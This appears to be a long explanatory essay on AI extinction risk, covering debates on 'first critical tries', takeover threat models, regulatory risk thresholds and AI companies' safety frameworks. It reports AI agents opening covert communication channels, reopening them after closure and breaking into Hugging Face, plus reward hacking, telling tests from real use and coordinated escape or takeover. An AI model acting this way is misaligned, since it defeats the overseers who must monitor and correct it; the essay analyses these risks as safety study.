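Yudkowsky clarifies in his 2026 essay that people do learn from weaker systems, but he doesn't think they will learn enough. One of his defenders compared this to a painter who asks whether she will sell enough pictures to pay the rent. Telling her that every sale brings in money doesn't answer her question.

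Carlsmith gives examples in which people did know enough. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, at least for the drinker, because the water could be poisoned, but poisoned bottles are extremely rare. The Moon landing was much harder, but it succeeded the first time because engineers had learned enough under similar, less dangerous conditions. A critical try is therefore frightening only if failure is reasonably likely, which depends on how closely earlier conditions resembled the new ones.

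In a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, separates "first" from "critical" in the phrase "first critical try." A try is "first" to the extent that it differs from earlier ones in ways that matter. The first rocket to reach orbit was very much a first try, but the eleventh flight of an identical space capsule hardly counts as one. A try is "critical" if its failure would be unacceptable. Developers could make a try less of a first by testing under very realistic conditions, or less critical by adding layers of monitoring and backup.

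Kokotajlo still thinks superintelligence would involve several first critical tries. Developers usually change many things at once between one model and the next. An AI might also change its aims after thousands of copies had spent weeks discussing them. Worst of all, it might be able to tell a test from real use. He compares this to a space capsule whose software can detect whether astronauts are aboard and may behave differently if they are, and whose code the engineers can't understand.

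Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, agrees that there will be critical tries but thinks preparation with weaker AIs could substantially reduce the risk. People could use those AIs for alignment research, have them do some of it themselves, and improve society's defences. The benefit would depend on how much time people had, how well they used it, and how similar the weaker AIs were to the stronger ones. Marks complains that Yudkowsky rarely discusses the best reasons for expecting this to work.

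Another participant in the discussion called the dispute quantitative. Both sides expect some lessons from weaker systems to transfer to stronger ones, but they disagree about how many. Yudkowsky thinks it would be absurd to claim that the step to superintelligence is smaller than the step from NASA's test chambers to space.

He is probably right about the size of the step, but a large step affects some safeguards more than others. A bank's limit on daily payments works as well on a clever agent as on a clumsy one, as long as neither can break into the bank or talk its staff into raising the limit. Reading a model's written reasoning could become useless as soon as the model learns to leave things out. Researchers would make more progress if they asked what change would make each method fail.

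### Which critical tries could people avoid?

The second step of the objection assumes that some AI will eventually be able to defeat humanity. Carlsmith questions whether this has to happen. He defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as the ability of an AI, or a group of them, to disempower humanity if it tried. As long as no AI has this ability, people don't depend entirely on its good intentions. He distinguishes four kinds:

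| Kind of advantage | What could happen | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other AIs. | Keep power spread out and defences strong, so that no agent gets too far ahead. |
| Coordination | Several AI agents could take over by working together. | Rely less on AIs to guard other AIs, and stop them from coordinating. |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents could disempower humanity by seeking power within a short period, without any agreement. | This is hard to prevent, because blocking communication isn't enough. |
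| Long-term correlation | The same could happen over a long period. | Notice and correct each attempt before the next one. |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI ever gains a unilateral advantage. But the best defence against one very capable AI may be other capable AIs. For example, a company might need one to protect its computers from an AI hacker, and an army might need one to face an enemy's AI. The more society depends on such AIs, the more likely they are to have a coordination advantage. People could reduce this dependence by using simpler tools that they can check themselves.

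They could also try to stop AIs from communicating, but the July incident is discouraging. OpenAI's agents found a way to exchange messages, and found another after the company closed the first. A company therefore can't assume its AIs are unable to coordinate just because it has closed the channels it knows about.

AIs might also act at the same time without communicating. A war could give many of them a better chance of success at once, or one AI's visible rebellion could prompt others to join in. The time between attempts matters a great deal. If one AI escapes in January and another in July, people may have regained control before the second escape. If the escapes are three days apart, they probably won't have. (Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, wouldn't require any AI to seek power deliberately.)

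Carlsmith's distinctions help people manage alignment because they identify conditions that people can watch and change before a takeover is possible. But people may not know when a critical try has begun, because an AI's chance of a successful takeover would probably rise gradually from one model to the next, with no clear sign that it had become high. Developers who rely on an AI being too weak to do harm also depend on their estimate of its abilities being right. OpenAI relied on such an estimate in July when it trusted the isolation of its test environment, and the estimate was wrong.

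### Does gradual progress give people more than one attempt?

Collier, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine Asterisk, argues that people will have more than one chance to get alignment right if AI progress is continuous, even if it is relatively fast. She thinks the argument that we get only one chance holds only if current AIs are so different from superintelligence that studying them can't teach us anything. Most researchers in the field expect enough continuity to make their work useful. Collier also recalls that Yudkowsky once predicted that AIs would go almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but they have spent years in between.

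Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), whose title abbreviates the book's. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers discover an asteroid so late that there is time for only one mission to deflect it. Engineers would use everything they had learned from earlier spacecraft, but they would still have only one attempt. Similarly, he argues, a failure with a weak AI may teach people something useful, but it isn't an attempt at the real goal. Harms agrees that slow progress would help. He adds that alignment work done on Monday must still be relevant on Tuesday, which slow progress doesn't guarantee.

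As a reader of Yudkowsky's essay observed, an asteroid usually sets a time limit. If the first mission fails and time remains, people can launch another. Unlike the asteroid, a superintelligence could itself prevent a second attempt.

Collier answered Harms in the comments. She admitted that she had overstated MIRI's position by tying it to an explosive increase in intelligence, but she still thought the book's story required a sharp break between the first dangerous AI and its predecessors. She also denied that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. Making a biological weapon, for instance, might take an AI many slow laboratory experiments, however intelligent it was. There could therefore be a wide range of capability in which AIs outperform human experts but can't defeat humanity, and what people do while AIs are in that range could decide the outcome.

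Harms is right that practising on an easier problem isn't a second attempt at the hard one. But Collier's point about the range matters more for management, because people might survive several failed takeovers within it and learn from them. Harms also conceded one of Collier's main complaints, that the book doesn't prove that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone.

Whether people get to learn from early, failed takeover attempts depends partly on how patient the AIs are. Suppose a misaligned AI has a 5% chance of taking over this year and a 60% chance next year (both figures are invented). If it tries now, people will probably stop it and learn a great deal, so it has good reason to wait. But if it expects its developers to replace it next month with a model that has different aims, it has more reason to try now. Gradual progress would therefore expose impatient AIs more often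 than patient ones, and the patient ones are more dangerous.

Gradual progress also helps only if there are signs of the danger along the way. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagines somebody who fears that a nuclear bomb will ignite the atmosphere, so he starts with a bomb a tenth of the size. If that goes well, he tries one twice as large, and so on. These small steps don't make the last test any safer unless the smaller explosions reveal something about what a larger one would do.

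### What recent failures suggest about transfer

The best evidence would come from following one fault and its remedies through several generations of models. The closest case is *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. A commenter under Harms's post gives OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 as examples from 2025. The commenter says AI companies knew about the problem before release but couldn't solve it quickly enough, although it later became less common. Collier thought they could have solved it if they had made it a priority.

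The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like the same fault with much more serious results. It partly supports Christiano, because people saw models cheating on tests long before any model broke into another company to do it. It also partly supports Yudkowsky, because whatever companies had learned in 2025 did not prevent the break-in. But it doesn't clearly show whether the earlier remedies work, because OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards.

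Other evidence from 2026 is also mixed. OpenAI's existing tests were inadequate for its long-horizon model, but the better behaviour that Shen and colleagues found in Claude Opus 4.5 extended to groups of agents. Some methods evidently still work in new conditions, but developers can't yet tell in advance which ones will.

Developers could measure this better by writing down, before training a new model, how often they expect it to cheat, deceive users or exceed its permissions, and then comparing those predictions with the results. Accurate predictions over several generations would be good evidence that they understood what carries over from one model to the next. Repeated surprises would be a reason to stop before building anything much more capable.

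Even a perfect record would not show how a model would behave if it had a real opportunity to take over, because none of the tested models would have had one. A model that behaved well in every test might have done so because it had nothing to gain by misbehaving. Kokotajlo therefore places much of his remaining hope in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which could let researchers detect a plan to deceive them before the model acted on it. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay replied that a company might detect such a plan and carry on anyway, for fear that a rival would catch up.

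### When management survives the objection

A reader interested in control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system on course, described Yudkowsky's three cases as failures of control. Viking's engineers lost their only means of correcting the lander. Mars Observer's engineers had no sensor that revealed the leak. The French underestimated how fast the Germans would move and overestimated how fast their own troops would.

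Suppose people need *D* days to notice a fault and *R* days to correct it, and the damage becomes irreversible after *L* days. They can prevent irreversible damage only if

*D* + *R* < *L*.

OpenAI was slow by this measure. About eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the discovery that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face could recover, but eight weeks might have been far too long if the agents had been trying to copy themselves onto computers around the world.

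Alignment is easiest to manage when something outside the AI's control limits the damage it can do. If a bank won't let an invoice agent pay out more than $10,000 a day, a business that takes a week to notice a fraud will lose at most $70,000 and can then fix the fault. With such a limit, people can learn by trial and error even if they are slow and their tests are poor.

If losses are unbounded, people must recognise a fault while it is still harmless, even if the AI is trying to hide it. They also need enough time to respond, a means of correction that the AI can't disable, and somebody with authority who is willing to act. According to one of Yudkowsky's readers, before the Chernobyl disaster at least two people had calculated how a reactor of that type could explode, but the authorities considered the repair too expensive.

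Most of today's AI products can cause only limited losses. An AI that designs its own successors could be the hardest case. It might pass its faults on to them, and its monitors would probably be AIs too, perhaps with the same faults. Competition would also leave less time to respond. In several of the AI Futures Project's war games, AIs warned their company's chief executive that they couldn't reliably align the next generation, and the chief executive told them to continue.

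The claim that alignment never ends strengthens the objection, because endless work could mean endless critical tries. Kokotajlo guesses that a single critical try would fail about a third of the time if the only problems were the need to get it right the first time and the usual optimism. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in two independent tries is 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%. After adding competitive pressure and the poor understanding of AI, he puts the chance of failure at about 80% or 90% if companies race ahead with their current plans. These numbers are one forecaster's guesses, but any constant risk per try makes at least one failure nearly certain over enough independent tries.

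People could survive an unlimited number of critical tries only if the risk kept shrinking quickly enough. If it started at one in three and halved each time, the chance of never failing would be about 47%. Marks and Kokotajlo both expect the number of tries to be limited, because people would eventually hand the work to AIs that could keep later generations safe. That handover would end the task for humans, so this reply to the objection relies partly on the view that alignment can be solved. It also depends on people recognising when an AI is trustworthy enough to take over, and that judgement is itself a critical try.

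Where losses are unbounded and people can't count on early signs or enough time to respond, the remaining way to manage the risk is not to build or run the system. Yudkowsky says good engineers succeed at dangerous projects partly because they know which ones to refuse. A nuclear engineer, for instance, would refuse to build a reactor with plain water as its only neutron absorber. Regulators also refuse to certify some aircraft, so waiting is an ordinary part of risk management. It works only if every developer able to build such an AI system also waits, or if somebody can make them wait.

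## How much residual risk is acceptable when extinction is possible?

Anyone who wants developers to wait until an AI system is safe enough has to say how safe that is. Aviation and nuclear regulators set numerical safety targets for machines, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. British regulators have explained in unusual detail how much risk of death one person may impose on another.

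### How regulators decide what is tolerable

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions in its 2001 document *Reducing risks, protecting people*. In the *unacceptable* region, HSE rules out an activity whatever its benefits, except in unusual cases. In the *broadly acceptable* region, the risk is so small that HSE doesn't usually ask for more safeguards. Between them are *tolerable* risks, which people put up with in return for benefits such as jobs and electricity. These risks must be properly assessed, periodically reviewed, and kept "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

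| One person's yearly risk of death | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that HSE would normally tolerate for workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them |
| 1 in a million | The level below which a risk is broadly acceptable |

These limits rarely matter in practice, because the risks in most British industries are well below them. Around the year 2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work each year.

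ALARP matters more. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which HSE considers the key case, the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. It held that one must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it. A company has to adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which one can write as

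cost ≤ *F* × (expected deaths prevented) × (value of preventing one death).

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document on chemical sites, valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It suggested that *F*, the number by which a safety measure's benefit is multiplied to set the most a company must spend on it, might rise from 1 to 10 as a risk approached the unacceptable region. If a new valve would prevent an expected 0.2 deaths over its lifetime, the company would have to pay up to £330,000 for it at a fairly safe plant and up to £3.3 million at a very dangerous one.

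HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It won't tolerate an industrial site where it expects an accident killing 50 or more people to happen more than once in 5,000 years. This limit comes from a political decision about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived beside large industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after some improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

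To cover accidents of other sizes, regulators draw an *F–N curve*, which shows the highest acceptable frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people. HSE's guidance on chemical sites used a line on which an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. The Dutch nuclear regulator requires it to be a hundred times rarer, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). HSE's guidance mentions research that casts doubt on this extra aversion to large accidents. Regulators also disagree widely on the limits themselves. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

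### When the loss is everyone

Extending the British and Dutch curves to the whole of humanity, about 8 billion people, gives these limits:

| Deaths | HSE's line, per year | Dutch curve, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 64 sextillion |

Nobody designed the curves for extinction, and HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam. The natural risk of extinction already exceeds both limits. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance of an asteroid or comet ending humanity's prospects at about 1 in a million per century, or 1 in 100 million a year, which is 8,000 times HSE's limit.

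Limits on individual risk don't account for how many people could die at once. If an AI system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone each year, each person's risk would be just within the UK Health and Safety Executive's limit for the public, but the expected number of deaths would be 800,000 a year.

ALARP can be very strict or very lax. At £1.65 million a life, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth about £13 billion, and a company might have to spend up to ten times that, £130 billion, to achieve it. But if nobody knows how to make a system safer at any price, its developer could argue that a 10% chance of extinction is as low as reasonably practicable. HSE prevents this by setting an upper limit on risk, above which ALARP is no defence, and this limit is the part of the approach that an AI company would most need to adopt.

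HSE also believes society rejects some risks because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". Taken literally, this would forbid an AI system with any chance of causing extinction. But as Alfonseca and colleagues pointed out, nobody can prove that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. People who reject this kind of risk still need a way to decide which possibilities are too remote to count.

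### The cost of managing a risk for ever

If the yearly risk of extinction is *r* and each year is independent, the chance of extinction within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. The same formula applies to repeatable accidents, such as slipping on an icy step, but humanity could not recover from extinction.

| Risk of extinction | Total after 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
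| 1% every year | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% every year | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 5% once, then none | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% in the first year, halving every year | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes *state risks* from *step risks*. A state risk grows with the time people spend in a situation, as when a family lives beside a volcano. A step risk comes from a single transition and ends with it, as when the family escapes by sea. A permanent solution to alignment would make AI a step risk, while managing it indefinitely makes it a state risk. At a constant 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk exceeds a one-off risk of 5% in year 52, so even a dangerous solution might be safer in the long run than very good management.

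This is a serious argument for the solution view, but it works only if accepting the 5% leads to permanent safety, which reaching Carlsmith's milestone wouldn't guarantee. Managers may also be able to lower the yearly risk, as airlines have done.

Ord says humanity needs *existential security*, a condition in which the risk to its long-term future is low and stays low. As with critical tries, the risk must keep falling but never has to reach zero. The halving risk in the table would total about 2% even over an infinite future. If it halved five times and then stayed at about 0.03% a year, the chance of catastrophe over the next thousand years would be 27%.

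It is hard to see who could promise such steady improvement. *Engineering Existential Risks* (Mitcham, 2021) discusses the philosopher Michael Davis's argument that engineers can plan a project only a little further ahead than they can expect suitable engineers to be available to run it. Davis puts this limit at two or three generations, and thinks engineers should refuse to work on projects like the nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. An AI system that needs expert supervision for centuries would be worse to leave to people who might have forgotten how it works, because buried waste at least stays much the same.

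Rare failures add up over many uses. Suppose a model performs 10 million tasks a day, and people want the yearly chance of it causing extinction to stay below 1 in 100 million. The chance per task would have to be below about 1 in 365 quadrillion. Confirming this from experience with 95% confidence would take about 300 million years of use without a catastrophe. Keeping nearly all tasks away from anything that could cause a catastrophe is more promising.

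### Proposed limits for AI

The best-known proposal comes from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if people accept a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, they should accept between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion for extinction. In testimony quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he gives a figure of about 1 in 100 million a year.

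The step from meltdowns to extinction is the weakest part of this reasoning. Extinction could kill a million times as many people as a meltdown, so it isn't clear why it should be only ten or a hundred times rarer. Russell's other comparison is better. Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell likens 1 in 100 million to the risk from an asteroid, which agrees with Ord's estimate. By this standard, AI would be allowed to add about as much risk of extinction as asteroids already pose.

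Russell told a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). He seems to have divided a total risk of 10% or more by a yearly limit. A 10% risk spread over a decade is about 1% a year, which is still a million times his limit.

He wants developers to prove they have met the limit before releasing a system. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compares merely slowing down to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60, and asks for "a barrier across the track".

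The physicist Max Tegmark proposed in 2025 that companies calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence before they build one. His precedent is the first nuclear test in 1945, where the physicist Arthur Compton later recalled that he would have stopped the project if the chance of the bomb destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Tegmark calls the equivalent figure for AI the "Compton constant". Scientists in 1945 could work from known facts about how atomic nuclei react, but a calculation about superintelligence would rest largely on guesses about how it would behave. The calculation would be useful mainly for making companies publish those guesses so that others could challenge them.

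Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies state how much risk is too much, though they don't propose a number. Companies would use this limit to decide which capabilities call for extra safeguards, then rely mainly on tests for those capabilities, because risk estimates are still unreliable. A limit chosen in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, so regulators may have to make their own estimates. Ideally, regulators should choose the limit too, since companies don't bear most of the harm.

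They also see a problem with counting only the risk that a company *adds*. If its rivals are about to release equally dangerous models, a company can say its own model adds little risk. The rivals can say the same, so all of them can behave recklessly while staying within their limits.

### What the experts' estimates are worth

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The public learned that such estimates were common. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes researchers who put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Paul Christiano, who had earlier defended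 learning from weaker systems, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

A 10% chance over ten years is just over 1% a year, about 100 times HSE's limit for the public and ten times its limit for workers. If Hubinger's estimate is right, the risk from AI is unacceptable by the ordinary standard for risk to an individual, so rejecting it doesn't require a special standard for extinction.

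Others are less worried. Franzen is more concerned about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne told Mint that she didn't expect "doom and gloom in the next five years", though she wanted work on the risks to start now.

Small changes in assumptions can change these estimates a lot. A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog arrived at 2.6% by multiplying the chances of five events: people build superintelligent agents (90%), ordinary training leaves them dangerously misaligned (30%), better methods fail too (30%), people then miss their chance to shut the AIs down (40%), and the AIs are able to defeat humanity (80%). Raising these to 95%, 50%, 50%, 60% and 90% gives almost 13%.

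Harms objects that people tend to give moderate probabilities at each stage, so almost anything looks unlikely when divided into enough stages. They may also overlook other routes to the same disaster, such as someone using an obedient AI to make a biological weapon, though the blogger gives misuse a separate 8%. Harms shows that the same method can also make extinction look likely. A 99% chance of humanity surviving each year seems optimistic, but it implies a 63% chance of extinction over a century.

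None of this makes the risk small. Someone who thinks 10% and zero are equally likely to be the right estimate should act as if the risk were 5%. Even 2.6% is far above every limit anyone has proposed, and the blogger himself thinks people should do much more to prevent a catastrophe.

Uncertainty also makes a very low limit almost impossible to meet. Ord and two colleagues pointed out in 2010 that an argument that a risk is tiny may contain a mistake. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of extinction at 1 in a billion, but one in 1,000 such safety cases is badly wrong and the real risk in those is 1%. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times Russell's limit. No developer today could give evidence strong enough to show that a system able to kill everyone if it tried meets that limit. The limit would in effect ban such systems, while allowing ones that are too weak or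 too restricted to kill everyone.

### Who may gamble with everyone's life?

Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports that Russell has also accused technology executives of playing Russian roulette. The comparison is serious because the executives are risking other people's lives as well as their own. HSE's limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, and a worker can at least look for a safer job, while nobody can opt out of extinction.

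Consent can't require all 8 billion people to agree, because a ban on advanced AI would also impose a risk on people who hadn't agreed to it, such as patients with a disease that AI might have helped to cure. Accountable officials usually decide instead. At Canvey Island, public bodies studied the danger, and ministers who answered to Parliament made the decision. An AI company's board has no comparable authority, and even a parliament represents only its own country.

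Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because survivors of the first could rebuild and humanity might continue for a very long time. Ord thinks a collapse or tyranny that people could never recover from would also destroy humanity's potential. Someone who doubts that we owe anything to people who may never exist can still object to 8 billion deaths.

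The same concern for the future is a reason not to give up on technology. Mitcham notes that Ord thinks a permanent freeze on technology would probably be an existential catastrophe too. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten responded to the claim that one should never bet everything, even on excellent odds, by arguing that refusing a technology *is* betting everything, because refusal is absolute, while people can develop a technology cautiously and in several ways. This is a good point against a permanent ban, but a pause is different because people can end it next year if it turns out to be a mistake.

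A safe superintelligence might also protect people from pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. Suppose these threats together carry a 0.05% yearly risk of extinction, which a safe superintelligence would remove. Waiting ten years to build one would then mean accepting about a 0.5% risk of extinction from these threats. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the extinction risk from AI from 10% to below about 9.5%, which seems a modest goal for ten years of research.

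### Growth, ageing and the best time to build

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones finds that how much extinction risk AI's benefits could justify depends heavily on how much people gain from becoming richer. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units, and each doubling of income adds 1 more. If AI doubled incomes six times, a year would be worth 12 units, so people should accept up to a 50% chance of extinction for that gain. If the first doubling adds 1 unit but each later one adds only half as much as the one before, a year is worth less than 8 units however rich people become, and they should refuse any risk above 25%.

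These numbers are invented, but Jones's results have the same pattern. In his model, a 1 in 3 chance of extinction can be acceptable under the first assumption, but the acceptable risk is much lower under the second. It rises again if AI also lengthens people's lives. The second assumption seems more realistic, since someone who already has a comfortable home and good food would probably not risk her life for a second home. Neither assumption accounts for whether the people at risk have agreed.

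In 2002, Bostrom called ordinary risk management ineffective against existential threats. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he weighs the risk of extinction against the benefit of longer lives, deliberately counting only people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette, because everyone alive today will die anyway unless somebody finds a way to stop ageing. If people now have about 40 years left on average and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400, building it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction is below about 97%.

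That figure depends on the 1,400 years, for which there is no evidence yet. It also leaves out future generations, for whom today's deaths from ageing are no reason to hurry. The comparison with surgery overlooks consent, since a surgeon asks the patient first. In many versions of Bostrom's own model, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, rather than simply to rush. He warns, though, that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

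A simplified version of his reasoning gives a rule for how long to wait. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If the risk from superintelligence is 10%, someone who cares only about people alive now should accept another year's delay if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future, and puts the risk from other dangers at 0.05% a year, a reduction of about 0.05 points is enough. Both should wait while research is making AI much safer each year, and they disagree only once progress slows. Nobody has measured how much a year of alignment research reduces the risk, and a good estimate of that would help this decision more than another guess at the total risk.

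## Have AI companies' risk frameworks lowered the bar?

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much risk their models may impose on everyone, whereas governments set the limit on a nuclear plant's risk to its neighbours. The companies explain how they decide in *safety frameworks*, published policies that link what a model can do to the safeguards it must have. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them.

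Critics say these frameworks let companies release dangerous models while sounding responsible. Much of the argument is about Anthropic, which withdrew a central commitment in its framework in February 2026.

### How a framework turns a test result into a decision

OpenAI's framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. In 2026 the company applied it to GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills.

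1. **Threshold.** The company describes a capability that would call for stronger safeguards. A model is Critical for hacking if it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.
2. **Evaluation.** Staff test the model. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It ran more tests and concluded on 1 September that Astra was, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.
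3. **Safeguards.** A Critical model needs stronger protection during development as well as after release.
4. **Decision.** The company's leaders judge whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leaders decided that they were, and released Astra.

The threshold was useful here because OpenAI warned the public more than three weeks before it was sure of the danger. But the final decision depended on what OpenAI counts as good enough. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) asks the company to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. When Google DeepMind announced the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, it wrote of reducing risks to "manageable levels".

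| Company | Version | Words for acceptable risk | How rivals matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4 (July 2026) | "justified by corresponding benefits" | Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models only in two competitive situations. |
| OpenAI | 2 (April 2025) | "sufficiently minimize" | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. |
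| Google DeepMind | 3 (September 2025) | "manageable levels" | Google DeepMind warns that its safeguards protect society only if other companies adopt similar ones. |

None of these phrases contains a number, so unlike HSE's limits for British workplaces, they don't let anyone work out whether a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe would be allowed. The newsletter ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found OpenAI's 2025 version clearer than the one before. But it objected that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

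Fortune (2025) described a more dramatic change, reporting that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model, or even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. This comparison is partly misleading, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model could do without them. The exception for rivals' releases did loosen the policy, though OpenAI promised to announce any use of it and to keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

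OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the new version yet.

### The charge against the companies

The critics complain that companies talk of "managing" or "mitigating" risk when they should promise safety. They also object that companies choose their own thresholds despite profiting from releasing models, and loosen their commitments when competition makes them harder to keep.

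Simeon Campos, who founded the French organisation SaferAI, made an early version of this case in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, published in October 2023, a month after Anthropic's first framework. In established risk management, an organisation first states how much risk it will accept and then checks whether it is within that limit. Anthropic started from capabilities, so readers couldn't tell what chance of a catastrophe its policy allowed. Campos also thought the policy's name was misleading because it implied that the scaling would be responsible.

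In 2025 he and several colleagues published an alternative, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Under it, a company would set a risk tolerance and translate it into pairs of thresholds, one for how dangerous a model is and one for how well the danger is controlled. For example, it might require that once a model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks, its safeguards block 99.9% of hostile requests (both figures are invented). Outsiders could check both numbers. They could also ask why the company thinks 99.9% keeps the risk within its tolerance, a question that would be harder to answer.

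In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) compare AI companies' practices with international standards at each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation. They conclude that emerging practices are often out of line with established risk management and may even undermine it. Under the standards, for instance, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning. The researchers don't put all the blame on companies, because scientists disagree about what to do in some areas and most AI standards predate general-purpose models.

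The complaint about language is the weakest of the three, because aviation regulators also set limits on failures instead of demanding perfect safety. Talk of managing risk does harm when it replaces a limit that could have stopped the company, which critics say happened at Anthropic.

### What Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic was therefore already speaking of acceptable risk in 2025, and its vocabulary hardly changed in 2026. But it gave up the requirement to stop training or deploying such a model if it couldn't make the model safe enough.

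Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is large for AI that could automate AI research. Version 3.4 recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that even its own chief executive couldn't misuse it to cause a catastrophe, and that the system is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic itself plans to research better security, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish the results. It says about the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

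Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful company paused while the others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admits that this situation had not yet arisen.

The employee who led the rewrite defended it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but conceded that people could easily think Anthropic had been "binding ourselves to the mast" and that the company was responsible for this impression. The older policy did allow Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without adequate ones. But a company gains trust by letting the public believe in a firm promise for more than two years, and critics can reasonably object when the company later points to the exception.

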